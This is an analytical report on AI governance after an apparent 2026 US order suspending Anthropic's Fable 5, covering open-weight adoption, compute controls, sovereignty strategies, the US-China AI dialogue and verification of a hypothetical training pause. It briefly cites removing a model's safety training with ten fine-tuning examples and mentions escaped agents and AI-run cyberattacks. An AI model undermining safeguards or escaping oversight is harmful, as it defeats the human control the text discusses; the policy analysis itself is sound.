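Vercel, an American company that passes software developers' requests on to many models, has better data. According to its *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), the share of tokens going to open-weight models rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, mostly because of DeepSeek's growth. GLM-5.2 was the eleventh most used model by the last week of June.

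The order can explain only a small part of that rise, because few customers depended on Fable 5. It was available for about four days and received 22 requests in that time for every 100 sent to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 stayed online, so it was the easiest replacement for most customers. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find any internal tools that called the suspended models and to disable or redirect them. A customer who redirected a tool to Opus 4.8 would still have been using Anthropic as its supplier.

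A more convincing test would compare customers by country. Both foreign and American customers had lost Fable 5, so if foreign customers left Anthropic faster, fear of the American government would be a likely reason. Neither Vercel nor *Quantitative Analysis* gives figures by country.

The shift toward open-weight models also began before the order. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that these models had reached about a third of use by late 2025, with Chinese models growing from the middle of that year. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 to 23% in late July, by which time the controls had ended and Kimi K3 had come out. Their weekly traffic still almost tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens, because total use grew even faster.

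Spending has shifted to open models much less than token use has. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending. On Vercel's service, the four leading American laboratories took 95% of spending in June. Customers were sending large volumes of low-value work to open models but still paying American companies for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

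## What can governments control, alone and together?

The US government can affect AI users in many countries by giving orders to a few American firms. Most governments have no frontier developer to give orders to. They can still make laws on data, investment and sales, and some can control the supply of something AI developers need.

### Matching the instrument to the layer

| Instrument | Who can use it | How fast it works | What it cannot reach |
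|---|---|---|---|
| Publication rules | States where researchers work | At once, for unpublished results | Anything already public, and research done elsewhere |
| Licences for hosted access or weights | States where frontier developers are based | Within hours for a hosted model | Downloaded weights and other countries' models |
| Chip controls | The United States and the few states whose companies supply chips or chipmaking machines | Over months or years, as existing chips age | Chips the rival makes itself, and much use of delivered ones |
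| Investment screening | States with authority over the company, its founders or the investor | Weeks or months before a purchase, longer to undo one | What the buyer's engineers have already learned |
| Data law | Any state whose people or organisations supply the data | Days to block a service, years to settle a court case | Copies already abroad |
| Market rules | Any state, though a threat to close a large market works best | Months for an inquiry, after years of law-making | Developers that sell nothing there, and private use of downloaded models |

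A government order takes effect fastest when one company can carry it out, as Anthropic did in June. A ban on using an open-weight model would be slower, because everyone with a copy would have to stop using it.

Governments can usually correct an excessive restriction more easily than a careless release. But lifting an order, as Commerce did after eighteen days, does not restore foreign customers' confidence that there won't be another.

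### Why compute looks like the best lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for controlling computing power. It argues that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it can be detected and measured, users can be denied access to it, and a few companies dominate its supply.

Frontier training is detectable because it needs a huge amount of equipment. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars and needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts of power. It also needs a large building, cooling and a grid connection, which are hard to hide.

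Suppliers can deny access to compute by refusing to sell chips. Two laboratories cannot both use a chip's full capacity at once, whereas any number of people can use the same paper or dataset. Regulators can also count chips and measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, but nobody has a comparable unit for an engineer's experience.

The chip supply chain is concentrated in a few companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, a Dutch company that leads the world in lithography, the process of printing circuits onto chips. This concentration gives governments a chokepoint, but the United States needs other countries' help to control it. If the Netherlands let ASML sell more machines to China, for example, that could undo part of an American restriction.

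These properties make compute a good way to control frontier training. Chip controls are less useful once a developer has released a model's weights, because they then limit only how much people can use the model. That limit still matters for the largest models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for running Kimi K3, far more than the ten needed just to hold its weights. But changing a model can take very little computing. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undermined a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. OpenAI hosted that model and could have checked the examples, but nobody could do so with a downloaded model.

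Inspectors can't tell who is using rented compute by looking at the building, but hosting companies can help regulators control its use. In July 2026 the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, told American officials that users normally reach frontier-scale open models through specialised hosting companies, which can verify customers, keep logs and limit use. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the association was arguing against restrictions on open weights, so it had an interest in this conclusion. The point still holds for models that most people cannot run at home.

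More efficient training is a greater problem for any fixed threshold. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continues, the compute needed after t months is

C(t) = C(0) × (1/2)^(t/8)

A level of ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training today would need 5 × 10²⁵ in eight months and 1.25 × 10²⁵ in two years. The largest Chinese training runs have already used more than this last amount. A compute threshold can therefore keep identifying the largest training runs while missing smaller ones that produce models with abilities that worried governments two years earlier.

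Lowering the threshold regularly would help, but it would also subject more companies to the rules. Universities and ordinary businesses might eventually need permission for routine work. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that badly designed compute controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

Gomes wants to build some of the controls into the chips themselves. With attestation, a chip would produce evidence of what it had run, which an inspector could check without relying on the operator's word. Other mechanisms could limit large workloads that lacked this evidence. This could help with rented compute, because the record would cover the work and not just the building. But Gomes accepts that chips already in use, large-scale attestation and the protection of civil liberties all pose problems. Most of the world's chips would also take years to get the new functions.

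### Three kinds of state

The United States and China host the leading frontier developers, so they can restrict a model before it leaves the developer's servers. But the more often they do this, the more reason other countries have to look for alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite its alliance with the United States.

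A state or bloc with a large market can make foreign developers meet conditions before they sell to its citizens. The European Union has this power, but it had no legal means of turning Fable 5 back on in June 2026.

Countries with neither a frontier developer nor a large market have power mostly over local users, data and land. Kenya, for instance, can set conditions for companies that want to run data centres on its geothermal energy. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, but Okolo and Raji describe it as non-binding guidance. The strategy covers risks that matter particularly to the Union's members, including electronic waste and the effects of data centres on water supplies. Okolo and Raji also find that most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America play little part in writing the international rules they later feel pressure to follow.

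Some countries fit more than one description. The Netherlands has no leading frontier developer, but its government has authority over ASML. The United Arab Emirates has a small population but a lot of capital, and the United Kingdom has a respected testing institute.

### A strategy for countries without a frontier developer

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that these countries combine several protections instead of trying to train frontier models. The table gives their rough cost estimates in US dollars, which do not cover every part.

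| Part of the strategy | What a government would do | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Access guarantees | Negotiate published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies | No estimate |
| Local inference | Run models for government and critical services on machines it controls | Tens to low hundreds of millions |
| Open-weight hedging | Store weights and adapt models to local languages and needs | Under ten million per adapted model, plus the machines |
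| Pooled capacity | Share computing centres with other countries | No estimate |
| Talent and evaluation | Train people to test, adapt and operate models | Tens of millions a year |
| Cyber resilience | Fix software flaws, protect passwords and monitor networks | No estimate |

For important services, they advise organisations to have at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and an open-weight model to fall back on. Organisations should keep the weights themselves and regularly practise switching to the model. Otherwise, a hospital may find out during an emergency that the model doesn't work with its record system.

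Local inference is probably too expensive for any single service. Penda Health's use of GPT-4o would cost less than 15,000 dollars a year, at about 40 dollars a day, so building a national computing centre just for its clinics would make no sense. A centre that also served hospitals, courts and tax offices would be easier to justify, especially if neighbouring countries shared the cost.

The open-weight hedge could also fail for political reasons. In July, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on access to Chinese open-weight models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies responded with a statement defending open weights, while some closed-model developers argued against them in Washington. If a country relied on an American company to host a Chinese model, the US government could cut off its access to both American and Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore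 advise keeping the weights and machines within the country.

Much remains out of reach even for a rich country such as the United Kingdom. Its government committed £2 billion to expanding public computing twentyfold by 2030, and in the year after January 2025 its public AI capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second). But its Isambard-AI supercomputer uses only about 5 megawatts, a small fraction of what a frontier training cluster needs. Despite this investment, British users lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else.

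Woodward and Rogoyski consider several objections to their argument:

- Controls on models may be futile because software spreads. They reply that even a control that eventually fails can shut a country out for months or years.
- AI's cyber abilities may level off, which would make an older model good enough. They think it would be unwise to plan on this, since the best models completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as models from eighteen months earlier.
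- The June order may have been an aberration. They expect governments to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

They also admit that much of their evidence of AI-run attacks comes from one company's account of how people misused its model, that the cost figures are uncertain, and that they generalise from a single withdrawal of access.

Their reply about software is convincing for countries that depend on the newest models, but less convincing where an older open model would do for ordinary uses. The access guarantee is the weakest part of the strategy because a small country could negotiate excellent terms and still have no way to enforce them against the United States or China. Local machines and trained staff would provide less capable AI, but a foreign government could not switch it off.

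### What countries want from AI sovereignty

States often call such plans sovereign AI, although few expect to make everything themselves. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, suggests "AI agency" as a better term, meaning a country's ability to make choices in its own interest. The memo draws on research with the Carnegie Endowment and a workshop held five days after the June order.

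A country can gain some protection if others need something from it. The memo lists scarce minerals, cheap energy, valuable local data and large numbers of customers. But it may be able to use such leverage only once, because if it cut off a mineral to recover access to a model, buyers would start looking for other mines.

Several middle powers could instead pool their purchasing power and build a "third stack", a set of open models and varied hardware that would not depend wholly on the United States or China. They would need common standards for buying and using AI. The United States might offer individual countries better terms to keep them from joining, which could break up the group before it produced anything useful.

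The United States could also guarantee another country access to frontier models in exchange for safety and security commitments. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance identifies several obstacles. Many countries do not trust American assurances, and some have little that Washington wants. In many middle powers and emerging economies, debates about sovereignty focus on dependence and market power, while cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue AI agents seem remote. Many foreign governments therefore treated the June order more as a demonstration of American power than as a warning about the model.

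These countries may still care about safety. A government might reasonably care more about lost jobs or an unreliable hospital tool than about a catastrophe that has not happened. An access agreement that also dealt with those problems would probably attract more countries.

### Three international designs

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues proposed a system of jurisdictional certification. A new international organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each state regulated the AI companies in its territory well enough. It would certify states rather than individual companies or models.

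Other states would then enforce the standards through trade. They could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to those countries. A country might have to adopt both restrictions to become certified. Trager and colleagues took ideas from existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well states oversee airlines.

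Certification depends on compute, markets and national legal control. It would put most pressure on a country that needed foreign chips or export customers, and less on one that had its own chips and customers. Customs officers would struggle to tell whether a shirt or a piece of software involved AI from an uncertified country. Poorer states might support a system that gave certified members access to chips, but it could exclude those that lacked the staff to meet the standards. The scheme would work badly unless both the United States and China joined, and it would not recall model weights already in circulation.

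Shared evaluation needs much less agreement. Two governments can test the same model, compare methods and publish a result, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot opened hosted access. They need access to the model and skilled staff. The results serve mainly as evidence for other instruments. Evaluators can warn others about a dangerous ability, but someone with legal power over the developer has to act on the warning.

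The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 requires even less. It lets them exchange information, and neither government gave up any control over its models, chips or companies.

### What the US-China dialogue has done since September

The two governments published nearly identical commitments under different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calling it the "AI Dialogue". Both said that they would discuss risks and benefits and create a channel for reporting incidents. The American text put the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese text put it in November. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

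On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

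In VOA's article *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge said that for the channel to work, each government would first need to make major companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff. He gave the example of an autonomous agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

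Each side would have reasons to withhold information. A full account of an incident could reveal a weakness in a leading model or a software flaw that the other country's hackers might use. A report without these details might be too vague to help the victim. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the governments protect sensitive information.

When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying the technology should not be "autonomous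 for major military actions". Among other things, the phrase leaves open how much a person must understand before approving an attack. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

The AsiaOne and Global Times reports do not mention a separate session of the dialogue or a working alert channel, though officials may have made progress without announcing it. The most definite public result since September is therefore a political statement about military AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

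### If two states agreed to pause training

Suppose the United States and China went further and agreed that for six months no company in either country would train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Each government could order its own companies to comply, but would also want to know whether the other was cheating.

A secret training run would need a lot of chips. If each H100 sustained 400 trillion operations per second, the number needed to cross the threshold within the six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, would be

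10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 15.8 million) ≈ 16,000 chips

By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures for a large cluster, these chips would cost roughly $500 million to $800 million and use about 21 to 29 megawatts. That is at least four times the power Isambard-AI uses. A new site of this size would be hard to conceal, but both countries already have many data centres that large. From outside, a data centre handling customers' requests may look much like one training a model.

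Satellite images and power records could therefore show that a breach was possible, but not that it had happened. Proof would require records of what the chips had run, either from the operators or from attestation built into the chips. Inspectors who could read those records might also learn valuable training methods. Under the American deemed-export rule, showing a Chinese inspector unpublished technology could require a licence.

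The other layers would provide some evidence too, but capability could also spread through them during the pause.

| Layer | What might reveal a breach | What could spread anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A researcher reports a secret run | Better methods reduce the compute needed |
| Model access | A company offers a surprisingly capable model | People keep using, adapting and distilling existing models |
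| Capital | Companies buy large amounts of equipment | Investors pay for smaller runs or for developers elsewhere |
| Compute | Power use, chip deliveries and workload records look suspicious | Companies train below the threshold or rent chips in a third country |
| Data | Very little | Developers continue to collect and generate training text |
| Legal control | Governments demand records from their companies | Developers in other countries remain free to train |

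The strongest evidence from model access would come too late, because a company would have finished training the model before offering it. A government that wanted a model only for its own use might never offer it to anyone.

Even perfect compliance would not freeze abilities. If efficiency kept improving at the rate Woodward and Rogoyski cite, a model that needed about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of the pause would need only 10²⁶ by the end. A company could then match it without exceeding the limit:

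1.7 × 10²⁶ × (1/2)^(6/8) ≈ 10²⁶

The two governments could lower the threshold each month to compensate. They would also need a rule for counting a model that one company trained to just below the threshold and another trained further. Without one, two lawful runs could produce a model above the threshold.

A pause might still be useful because it would delay the largest training runs and give evaluators time to test existing models. It would limit one expensive route to new abilities, but it couldn't guarantee that abilities would stop improving. Either country could use the September dialogue to complain about a suspected breach, but the published terms give neither a right to inspect the other's data centres.

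### Does national control make AI safer?

Supporters of national control can point to its speed, since a government that discovers a dangerous ability can act at once, whereas an international agreement could take years. Controls on chips and access may also keep a rival behind while defenders prepare. Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against Chinese models that he says are dangerous and are being used by hackers in cyberattacks.

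The opposing argument is that controls make rivals less willing to share the information they need to manage common dangers. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the American rule on remote access to chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China could also exert pressure through mineral exports, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new chip curbs as one of several tests of the two countries' improved relations.

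Recent events do not fully support either view. Competition had not ended cooperation, since Trump and Xi endorsed human control of AI even though the chip rule took effect on the day they met. But diplomacy also restrained the controls. Trump had reportedly put off tougher chip limits and said before the trip that it would be unwise to "insult China". Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, told a panel covered by VOA that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

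How much each approach helps depends on where the danger comes from. If the main threat is a rival government with a better model, denying it chips and access could improve safety even if it does some harm to diplomacy. If the main threat is an escaped agent or a criminal using downloaded weights, both countries could be victims, and each may need information that only the other has. Alerts about such incidents help both countries even while they compete. A pause would be much harder, because each country would have to let the other check the work it most wants to keep secret.

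Governments could reduce the conflict by changing how they impose controls. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that producer states publish their criteria and keep access open for allied cyber defenders when they restrict a model for everyone else. Under that system, a British hospital's security team might have kept access to Fable 5 in June while Anthropic repaired its safeguards. Anthropic would first have needed a reliable way to identify the team, and it had none on the evening the order arrived.
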